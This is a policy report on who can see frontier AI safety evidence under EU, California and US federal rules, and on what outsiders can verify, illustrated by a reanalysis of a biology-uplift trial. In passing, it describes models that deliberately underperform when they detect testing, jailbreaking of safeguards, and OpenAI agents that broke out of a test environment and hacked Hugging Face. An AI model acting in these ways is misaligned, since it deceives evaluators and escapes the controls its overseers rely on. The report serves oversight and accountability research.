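# Loss of independent scrutiny when frontier AI safety evidence goes only to regulators

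## What safety evidence do AI developers produce, and who sees it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies train such models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour, and they keep records of what goes wrong. A model's safety evidence consists of test results, methods, incident records and the arguments that the model is safe enough to build, use or release. The companies publish some of this evidence and keep some to themselves. Recent laws in Europe and the United States require them to give a further part to government agencies that hold it in confidence, an arrangement called regulator-only disclosure in this report.

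Independent scrutiny means examination by people whom neither the developer nor the agency controls. Four groups do most of it. Academics rerun tests or recompute results to check the conclusions. Safety researchers study the methods and failures to build better tests and safeguards. Journalists compare a company's public account with what happened. Civil-society groups check companies against the law and their own promises. In September 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog, complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Fortune).

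### What a developer knows about its own model

Anyone with an account can question a released model, but outsiders see only the finished product. The developer also has earlier versions, versions with the safeguards removed, and the logs. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest official inventory of this material. It lists what a developer should document to show that it complies with the European Union's AI Act.

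Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw, or how much uplift it gives (how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than without it). The results depend heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with good prompts, tools and extra training. A model that refuses a request in a public chat window may still be able to carry it out. A developer can check by testing a version with few or no safeguards, but outsiders usually cannot.

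Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections resist attack. Testers try to get past them, for example by jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model answers what it should refuse), and count how often they succeed. Publishing the count does little harm, but publishing the prompts that worked could help others misuse the model, and much of the argument for confidentiality is based on that risk.

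Developers use alignment tests to check whether a model behaves as they intend when it has the chance to do otherwise. Deception is especially hard to test for. The Code's definition of deception covers a model that notices it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, which would also make its capability results unreliable. A reader would need the transcripts as well as the scores to tell a weak model from one that was holding back.

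Internal-use records cover how a company uses a model within the company, before release or without ever releasing it. Developers use their models to help build, supervise and evaluate other models. Outsiders cannot even test a model that has not been released.

The last kind of evidence concerns incidents, such as theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or a cyberattack that a model carried out. The victim may know that something happened, but the developer holds the inputs and outputs that would explain why.

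### System cards and risk reports

A system card is the public document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests at release. The California Legislature's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a transparency report, and a system card counts as one if it contains the required items. Most of these are basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their own safety framework.

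Because the law requires only summaries, a developer need not describe its test questions, scoring or elicitation methods. It may also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow. The law encourages developers to publish much more, but a few pages could meet the requirement.

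A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. One example is the Safety and Security Model Report under the European Code, which requires much more than California's minimum. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it has allowed, and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must supply all relevant test results and explain how it ran each test, including the tasks, the scoring, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with those of humans. For each relevant test, it must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. It must also describe the limits of its safeguards and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

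Suppose a developer has tested whether its model helps novices plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. A system card at the California minimum could cover this in one sentence, saying that the company assessed biological risk and found it below its threshold. Critics could dispute only that conclusion. A Model Report would include the tasks, the scoring rule, the human comparison and a handful of actual answers, so critics could also object that the tasks were too easy or the scoring too strict. Five samples are too few for a full reanalysis (recomputing the study's conclusions from its data), but the AI Office, the European Commission's body for enforcing these rules, can ask for more.

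### Europe: full reports to the AI Office, summaries for the public

AI developers send unpublished safety evidence to the AI Office, California's Office of Emergency Services, and the US federal government. The federal government reviews new models before release.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, and those that don't must demonstrate other adequate means. The Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's page for the Code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on August 2, 2025,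 and the Commission's powers to demand information or access to a model began a year later.

A company that signs the Code must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, with an interim version in the meantime. The company must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant about the model has changed.

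Incident reports have separate deadlines. The company has two days to file a first report when its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must file a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The Code's commitment on incidents does not require the company to publish any of these reports.

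Companies must publish a summary of a Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary need only describe the results and the safeguards at a high level, and none is required for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The measure does not specify who decides when publication is necessary, so the first judgement presumably falls to the developer. An outsider would have to dispute that judgement without having seen the report.

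Confidentiality rules cover whatever the AI Office obtains. Article 55(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to all information and documentation obtained under Article 55, including trade secrets. Samwald and colleagues repeated the point in the Code's recitals.

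Their glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results from the same data, techniques and conditions, so that other researchers and engineers can validate the work. A developer may show this through successful reproduction by independent third parties, or by securely releasing enough of its test data, code and methods to the AI Office. Under this definition, a test can count as reproducible even if no outside researcher has ever tried to reproduce it.

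### California: summaries and incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services

In California, who sees a developer's risk evidence depends on whether the model is released or used inside the company. For a released model, the risk summaries go into the public transparency report. For internal use, a large developer sends a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The Office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to disclose internal-use assessments publicly, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

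The Office therefore sees much less than its European counterpart. It receives a summary of an assessment, and the developer does not have to include the tests, scores or transcripts. If the developer made an error in the underlying work, the Office would have little evidence for detecting it, and nobody else outside the company would have any.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers access to model weights or loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material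 risk of contributing, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California, the hack did not meet the threshold for a report. It does seem to fit the European category of serious cybersecurity breaches. So an incident may never be reported through the confidential channel, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was.

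The California Legislature exempted the incident reports, the internal-use summaries and reports from whistleblowing employees from the California Public Records Act, which journalists and others use to request state documents. It said such reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The same statute opens with a finding that access to information about frontier AI capabilities would significantly benefit public trust. Starting in 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed.

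| Evidence | Agency, and when it receives the evidence | What the public gets | When the public gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | AI Office, by the time the model goes on the market; up to 15 business days later in some cases | A summary with removals, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | The Code sets no date |
| EU serious incident reports | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities; first report within 2 to 15 days | Nothing under the Code | Never under the Code |
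| California risk assessments for a released model | No routine filing | Summaries in a transparency report or system card | At or before release |
| California internal-use risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services; a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Nothing | Never under the law |
| California critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Anonymised totals, through the yearly report to the Legislature and governor | From 2027 |

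California may soon change the rules listed for it in this table. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), they would widen incident reporting and cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours. Legislators could propose new bills from December 7. The two changes would give the agency more evidence sooner, but would not by themselves give the public any.

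### Reviewers, and the mixture of public and confidential

Some outsiders have reviewer access, which means they see non-public material on conditions, usually under an agreement with the developer. Under the Code, a developer must include in its Model Report any available reports from independent external evaluators, so far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. They set up a register and a voluntary state credential but, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, they do not require any developer to undergo an audit. Reviewer access lets people outside the company and the agency see the evidence, but only if one of the two has let them in.

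Most regimes mix these kinds of access. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes the idea behind California's version, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the claims. Outsiders can read the published evidence but have no guaranteed role in verifying it. The question is therefore what the four groups lose when evidence is confidential. In Europe, the confidential evidence includes the test tasks, scoring, sample answers and incident reports. In California, it includes nearly everything about how companies use their most capable models before anyone else can.

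## What can outsiders learn about the US government's review of new models?

The US federal government has withheld both the safety evidence from its reviews of new models and the rules for those reviews. The European and Californian rules on handing over safety evidence are public, though some of the evidence is not. By December 2026, most of what outsiders knew about the US review came from leaks, a lawsuit, and the government's list of documents it was refusing to release.

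### A classified benchmark and 30 days of early access

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave federal agencies 60 days to set up the review. They had to create classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and set a threshold above which the government calls it a "covered frontier model". They also had to write a voluntary framework for developers, which the order did not classify. A developer that takes part asks the government whether its new model is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government exclusive access for up to 30 days, then gives access to "trusted partners", which are outside organisations selected for early access. The order never defines a covered frontier model, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the pro-democracy non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit to obtain the framework.

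The Treasury Department, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) build the benchmark. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, then decides whether a model crosses the threshold, as Hickok explained in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026).

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy think tank, objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and rules on who meets it, and that no outsider with the right technical expertise can catch a mistake in the standard or the rulings. This slightly understates how many people are involved, since the other agencies help to build the benchmark. But as far as outsiders can tell, none of those agencies has the job of checking the director's decision,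 and they all answer to the same president.

If the benchmark wrongly flagged a harmless model, the mistake would probably still come to light, because the developer would lose up to 30 days of sales and would have good reason to complain, provided that officials told it the result. Hickok expected companies to learn their own scores, although staff without a security clearance might not. Nobody in the process has a similar reason to complain when the benchmark wrongly clears a dangerous model. For example, if testers gave a model poor tools or too little time to break into a system, it could score below the threshold, and the developer could release it without the 30-day review. Outside researchers would know neither the tests nor the score, so they could not point out that the testers had failed to draw out the model's full ability.

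The Federation wants the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres do not depend on developers for funding, and they already have the secure facilities that classified work requires. A second technical opinion would be worth having, but the centres work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be much less independent of the reviewing agency than of the developers. Their findings about a classified benchmark would presumably stay classified too.

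The order does not require the government or the developer to publish results, or even to disclose that a review took place. Hickok also pointed out that the agencies need not send Congress an unclassified summary, and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has no role. Congress could still ask questions, but it would need to know what to ask about.

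### A finished framework that only some companies have seen

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Two days later, an unnamed White House official acknowledged to reporters that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

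On August 4, officials briefed a group of companies on the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those companies agreed to the arrangement. Everyone else had to rely on leaks, the most detailed of which appeared in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). People briefed on the meetings told Axios that a covered model is one that is closed (the developer doesn't release its weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework did not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would join the review.

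If the leak is accurate, the framework leaves out open models, so the government's secrecy covers the models that outsiders are least able to examine. Researchers can download an open model, remove its safeguards and test it as they like, which they cannot do with a closed one. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to public release. That makes the government's results more relevant to what customers will use, but the review could miss models in internal use.

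Many of the critics accepted some secrecy. In *SCOOP* (2026), Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Gold reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged Trump to publish the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praised the administration's efforts on AI before asking for the text.

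In mid-October, Conner reported in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects researchers as well as diplomats, because a foreign government's testing institute might publish findings that the US government would withhold, but only if developers are free to give it the model.

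### The freedom-of-information suit

Protect Democracy requested records about the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sent requests to the Treasury, the White House science office, the Office of the National Cyber Director (which coordinates cyber policy for the president) and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (which runs export controls). It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms on which they took part and the legal basis for the programme, but not for the classified benchmark or its thresholds.

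Protect Democracy (2026) told the court in a sworn declaration that the cyber director's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group appealed the next day and sued on September 1. It argued that the records would be out of date within weeks, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and the government may apply the framework to each one.

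The complaint also described how the secrecy hinders safety researchers. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and two outside evaluation groups published detailed accounts within about six weeks, which let other developers and evaluators start working on protections against a repeat. But they could not find out whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure, or whether their protections would duplicate or conflict with federal requirements.

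By September 15, the science office had released 132 pages. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus published screenshots of the pages, which officials had almost entirely blacked out. He wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that he could learn little more than that the science office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

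That same day, in a joint report to the court, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record. The government refused all four on October 30, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and said they could not release any part of them.

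The refusal did produce one useful document, an index of the withheld records. Protect Democracy had asked for it in *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), with a description of each record and the legal grounds for withholding it. Courts expect agencies to supply such an index so that requesters have something to dispute. The table gives the index's contents as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

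| What Protect Democracy asked for | What the government listed | Pages released | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework's text | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31; 7 pages | 0 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Documents identifying the trusted partners | 28 messages to AI developers, June 25 to September 17; 46 pages | 0 | 1, 3 and 4 |
| The legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws | A draft executive order, dated May 24; 7 pages | 0 | 5 |
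| The terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE | No record | 0 | None |

Exemption 1 protects national security information. Exemption 3 protects material that another statute keeps secret, and here the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers privileged material such as presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice.

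Outsiders can learn a little from the descriptions of the withheld messages alone. By June 25, five weeks before the date on the finished framework, officials had treated at least one model as covered and had approved partners to use it before release. They said they withheld the messages because the partners came from confidential customer lists, which suggests that a company's chance of early access depends partly on whether it already buys from the developer. The letter did not reveal which developers take part, which models are covered or what the framework requires.

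Some of the legal grounds look open to challenge. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, but a White House official acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified. Either someone classified it later, or the official was mistaken, or the claim is weak. The government also invoked the exemption for privileged material to withhold a text that its staff had reviewed with private companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told The Daily Signal that the cyber director's office and the agencies carrying out the order have no executive privilege. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by November 6.

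### The federal testing centre stops publishing

Until June 2026, outsiders could also learn about new models from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. CAISI tested models before release and published reports on what they could do and how they compared. It was a civilian agency, so it could share its findings with other researchers.

About a week after Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also had it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI kept testing models internally. OpenAI was among the companies that defended CAISI in talks with officials.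 Published government tests benefit developers because customers can trust them more than a developer's own tests.

The pause has outlasted the reason officials gave for it. They finished the framework by August, and that month members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The unit was still not publishing its research in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent director. Its annual budget was $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

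Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions, so this claim is less well supported than the halt in publication. Critics fear that, if it is true, officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the tech industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A better-funded centre might run better tests and still publish none of them, leaving outsiders no way to tell whether anyone had softened the results.

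The people involved have changed recently, but the secrecy has so far continued. In November, the administration replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Democrats had already accused the administration of being slow to explain a run of outages caused by fixes for software flaws that AI had found. They were set to take control of Congress in January 2027, which would give them more power to demand documents.

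On December 3, officials met six companies that had signed a separate voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also announce a process for setting up internal controls. None of the milestones the White House listed involves publishing test results.

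### The case for keeping the review private

A Semafor columnist defended the administration while conceding that secrecy does not inspire confidence. The columnist's main argument was that there is not much to hide yet, because nobody fully understands how large language models work, companies know far more about AI safety than the government does, and no agency can certify a model as safe. The columnist compared the present to the early days of aviation, before decades of regulation and engineering made flying safe. On this view, the real purpose of the review is to give the government a head start on what is coming, especially new ways to attack and defend computer systems, which it would want to keep private anyway.

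The little that outsiders have learned fits the first part of this argument, and the government may well have no sophisticated method to conceal. The framework is seven pages long and, according to the leak, does not clearly define its main terms. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

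However, it would be important to know if the method were rudimentary. Companies give the government first access to their most capable models because of this review, and the public may assume that a model on sale has passed a serious test. If the test is rudimentary, researchers could say so and suggest better ones. The comparison with aviation also supports disclosure, because people learn from accidents when they can find out what went wrong.

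The argument about a head start is stronger. If the government learns that a new model can break into a widely used system, publishing that result before anyone has repaired the system would help attackers. The tests could be just as sensitive, since Hickok accepted that an adversary could work out from them which attacks the government can detect. These risks are a reason to withhold particular results and test questions, perhaps for a limited time. They do not explain why the public cannot know who takes part, how officials choose trusted partners, or what legal authority they rely on. Withholding that information makes it harder to check for favouritism, and publishing it would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

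### What the public record shows about Claude Mythos 5

Outsiders can trace the federal intervention involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 more closely than any other. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive on June 12, and within 90 minutes the public worldwide had lost access to Mythos 5 and another model, Claude Fable 5. The Bureau used an export-control power that the government had never used to control access to an AI model. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 for a limited set of trusted partners that government agencies had chosen. On June 30, the Bureau lifted its controls on both models.

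Outsiders know this much largely because the models became unavailable while people were using them. When a model launches on schedule, outsiders can't tell from the launch whether the government reviewed it and raised no objection, found that it fell below the threshold, or never received it.

Even for Mythos 5, outsiders cannot establish what the government found. Officials had until August to create the benchmark, so in June they may have had no threshold to apply. Nobody has published the tests they ran, if they ran any, or the names of the trusted partners. Outsiders also don't know what changed in the 18 days before the Bureau lifted its controls. Anthropic may have fixed a weakness that officials had found, in which case other developers should check their own models for it. Or officials may have decided that their concern was mistaken, which would mean that their way of judging models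 needs to improve.

Researchers with access to Mythos 5 can test it now, and they can read whatever Anthropic publishes about its risk assessments. But Anthropic may have changed the model or its safeguards since June 12, so neither would be conclusive. Some of the 28 messages that the government withheld in October may concern Mythos 5, since the earliest dates from June 25, when the controls were still in force. They could equally concern OpenAI, which Protect Democracy believes was then negotiating its own agreement to limit new models to partners vetted by the government.

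## What can researchers check when safety evidence is published?

How much outsiders can check depends on how much a developer publishes. If it publishes only a conclusion, they can check only whether that is consistent with its other statements. If it adds a summary, its methods and scores, or its raw data, they can, depending on the detail, recalculate its figures, compare it with other developers or reanalyse the data. If it also lets them use the model, they can try to replicate the study by running it again to see whether the result recurs.

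### Five levels of detail

In 2024, Meta said it had tested its Llama 3.1 model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that readers could not tell whether Meta had tested the model with or without its safeguards. Outsiders could compare Meta's conclusion with its other statements, but they had no figures to check.

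Anthropic published a summary of whether its Claude 3 and 3.5 models had crossed set thresholds of dangerous ability. Critics can use it to follow how the models change and ask whether the company's protections have kept up, but they can't tell whether a model only just stayed below a threshold. Anthropic also said it had tested a "low-refusal" version but didn't report how often that version refused, so a low score might partly reflect refusals.

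OpenAI's system card for its o1 model described the test methods and gave scores for versions with and without safeguards. With this much detail, outsiders can work out margins of error, question whether a test was too easy, and compare developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out the tests of eight developers side by side. Readers can see, for example, that Anthropic ran its final safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, but didn't test for chemical risk. Comparing scores is harder, because developers often run different tests, or the same test in different ways.

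With the raw data and transcripts, researchers can reanalyze the results. They can read the transcripts for signs that the model refused or deliberately underperformed, rescore the test without a faulty question, and check whether the conclusion holds under a different statistical method.

To replicate a safety test, researchers usually need more access to the model than an ordinary account provides. They need the version that the developer tested, the same prompts and tools, and the test questions. If the model or the questions are private, outsiders cannot repeat the test, even if the developer describes it in great detail.

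| What outsiders have | Example | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bare conclusion | Meta on Llama 3.1 | Consistency with the developer's other statements |
| Summary | Anthropic on Claude 3 and 3.5 | Consistency over time and with the developer's own thresholds |
| Methods and numbers | OpenAI on o1 | Recalculation, comparison between developers, criticism of the method |
| Raw data or transcripts | Individual answers and scores | Reanalysis |
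| The model, plus the tests and settings | A released model and a public test | Replication |

### A worked example: does AI help beginners in a biology lab?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) gives outsiders enough information to carry out several of these checks. It reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do hands-on laboratory work that could be misused. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

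The participants worked for up to eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. They had five tasks, which together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

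A reader can work out from those percentages that the headline result depends on nine people who succeeded. If the groups had 77 and 76 people, four successes in the first group give 5.2% and five in the second give 6.6%. Swapping the group sizes doesn't work, because four out of 76 is 5.3% and five out of 77 is 6.5%. Hong and colleagues confirmed both the group sizes and the counts in the body of the paper.

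Researchers can also use the counts to check the statistical test. Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which here gives the probability that at least four of the nine successes would fall in the AI group if AI made no difference. Repeating the calculation gives 0.759, the same as the published figure. A probability this high means the trial found no sign that AI helped people finish the core tasks.

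However, a trial can find no sign of an effect because there isn't one or because the trial is too small to detect it. A confidence interval helps to distinguish these. It gives the range of differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. The textbook formula for a 95% interval takes the difference between the two rates and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

- Difference: 4/77 − 5/76 = −0.0138
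- Standard error: √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.0381
- Interval: −0.0138 ± 1.96 × 0.0381, or about −8.8 to +6.1 percentage points

This formula is unreliable with so few successes. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got a range of −9.9 to +6.9 points. With either method, the data are compatible with AI making success considerably less likely or about twice as likely, since adding 6.9 points to the internet group's 6.6% would roughly double it.

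The trial was so uninformative on this question because far fewer people succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. After the trial, the team calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, which would be an increase from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%. But the interval excludes an improvement as large as the 21.6 points the team had planned for.

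### Why the same trial produced an estimate of 1.4

Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. This seems to contradict the main result, in which the AI group did slightly worse. The two figures measure different things. The main result counts only people who completed all three core tasks, while the estimate of 1.4 uses successes and failures on all five tasks, including those of people who got only partway. The individual tasks show why this matters:

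| Task | Difference in success rate, AI minus internet | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | +4.2 points | −8.6 to +16.9 |
| Growing cells | +13.6 points | −1.8 to +28.1 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 points | −14.9 to +9.2 |
| Producing a virus | +6.3 points | −5.2 to +17.8 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 points | −5.6 to +13.4 |
| All three core tasks | −1.4 points | −9.9 to +6.9 |

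The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but the interval for every difference includes zero. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. The model estimated a ratio of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, while the raw counts give 0.79.

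The estimate of 1.4 deserves less weight than a result planned in advance. Hong and colleagues decided on this analysis after seeing the results, and they chose the model from four candidates. They also had to assume that results on the five tasks are informative about similar tasks. Still, the pooled estimate uses much more information than the nine successes do, and they were open about its limits. A careful reader would conclude that AI in mid-2025 probably gave beginners modest help with some tasks, but that this trial doesn't show whether it helped them finish the whole sequence.

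### What "no significant difference" would hide

If a developer had run this trial and told a regulator only that it found "no significant difference", the statement would have been true. But an official could reasonably have taken it to mean that AI doesn't help beginners, because the filing would have included neither the nine successes nor the interval.

It would also hide the result for growing cells. The AI group had a success rate of 68.8%, compared with 55.3% for the internet group, and succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in rates narrowly missed statistical significance when Hong and colleagues counted everyone assigned to a group. When they counted only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Counting everyone is safer, because the people who stay may differ between the groups. But a regulator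 who knew that the result depended on this choice would probably want to ask more about it.

The filing would also omit partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the comparison group. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn that early progress into completed tasks.

Some of the missing details would make AI look less useful. Participants who used AI became less convinced over time that it was helping, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Other details limit how far the result applies to newer models or more skilled users. For instance, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The team warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

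A developer could also leave out changes to the plan. After their trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for successfully producing a virus to a fifth of its original level, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original. They made the change before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one result. Outsiders can judge that explanation because the team reported the change.

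Published detail also lets readers find questions that a paper leaves unanswered. Hong and colleagues described the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as "non-completers". In the AI group, 68.8% of the 77 people succeeded at growing cells, which is 53 people, but only 51 of them had attended enough sessions. Two non-completers must therefore have succeeded, and the same calculation gives two more in the internet group. Most likely, the term refers to finishing the trial, and the team still counted any task these people had completed. This would not change the conclusions, but a team repeating the analysis would need to know it.

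Hong and colleagues published their analysis code and their statistical plan, which they had registered before learning who was in which group. Anyone with the participants' records could rerun the code and change its assumptions. Replicating the trial would be much harder, because it would take another 150 or so beginners, a suitable laboratory, and two months. Researchers would also need the companies to switch off their filters again. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped with the original study, but a critic of those companies might not get the same help.

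### What outsiders have found in developers' own reports

Developers' reports usually contain much less than this. To make them easier to assess, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological ability. The criteria include whether the developer gives the number of questions, explains how it scored the answers and reports how well human experts did.

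In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. They judged most tests twice, independently, and then invited the companies to dispute their judgements.

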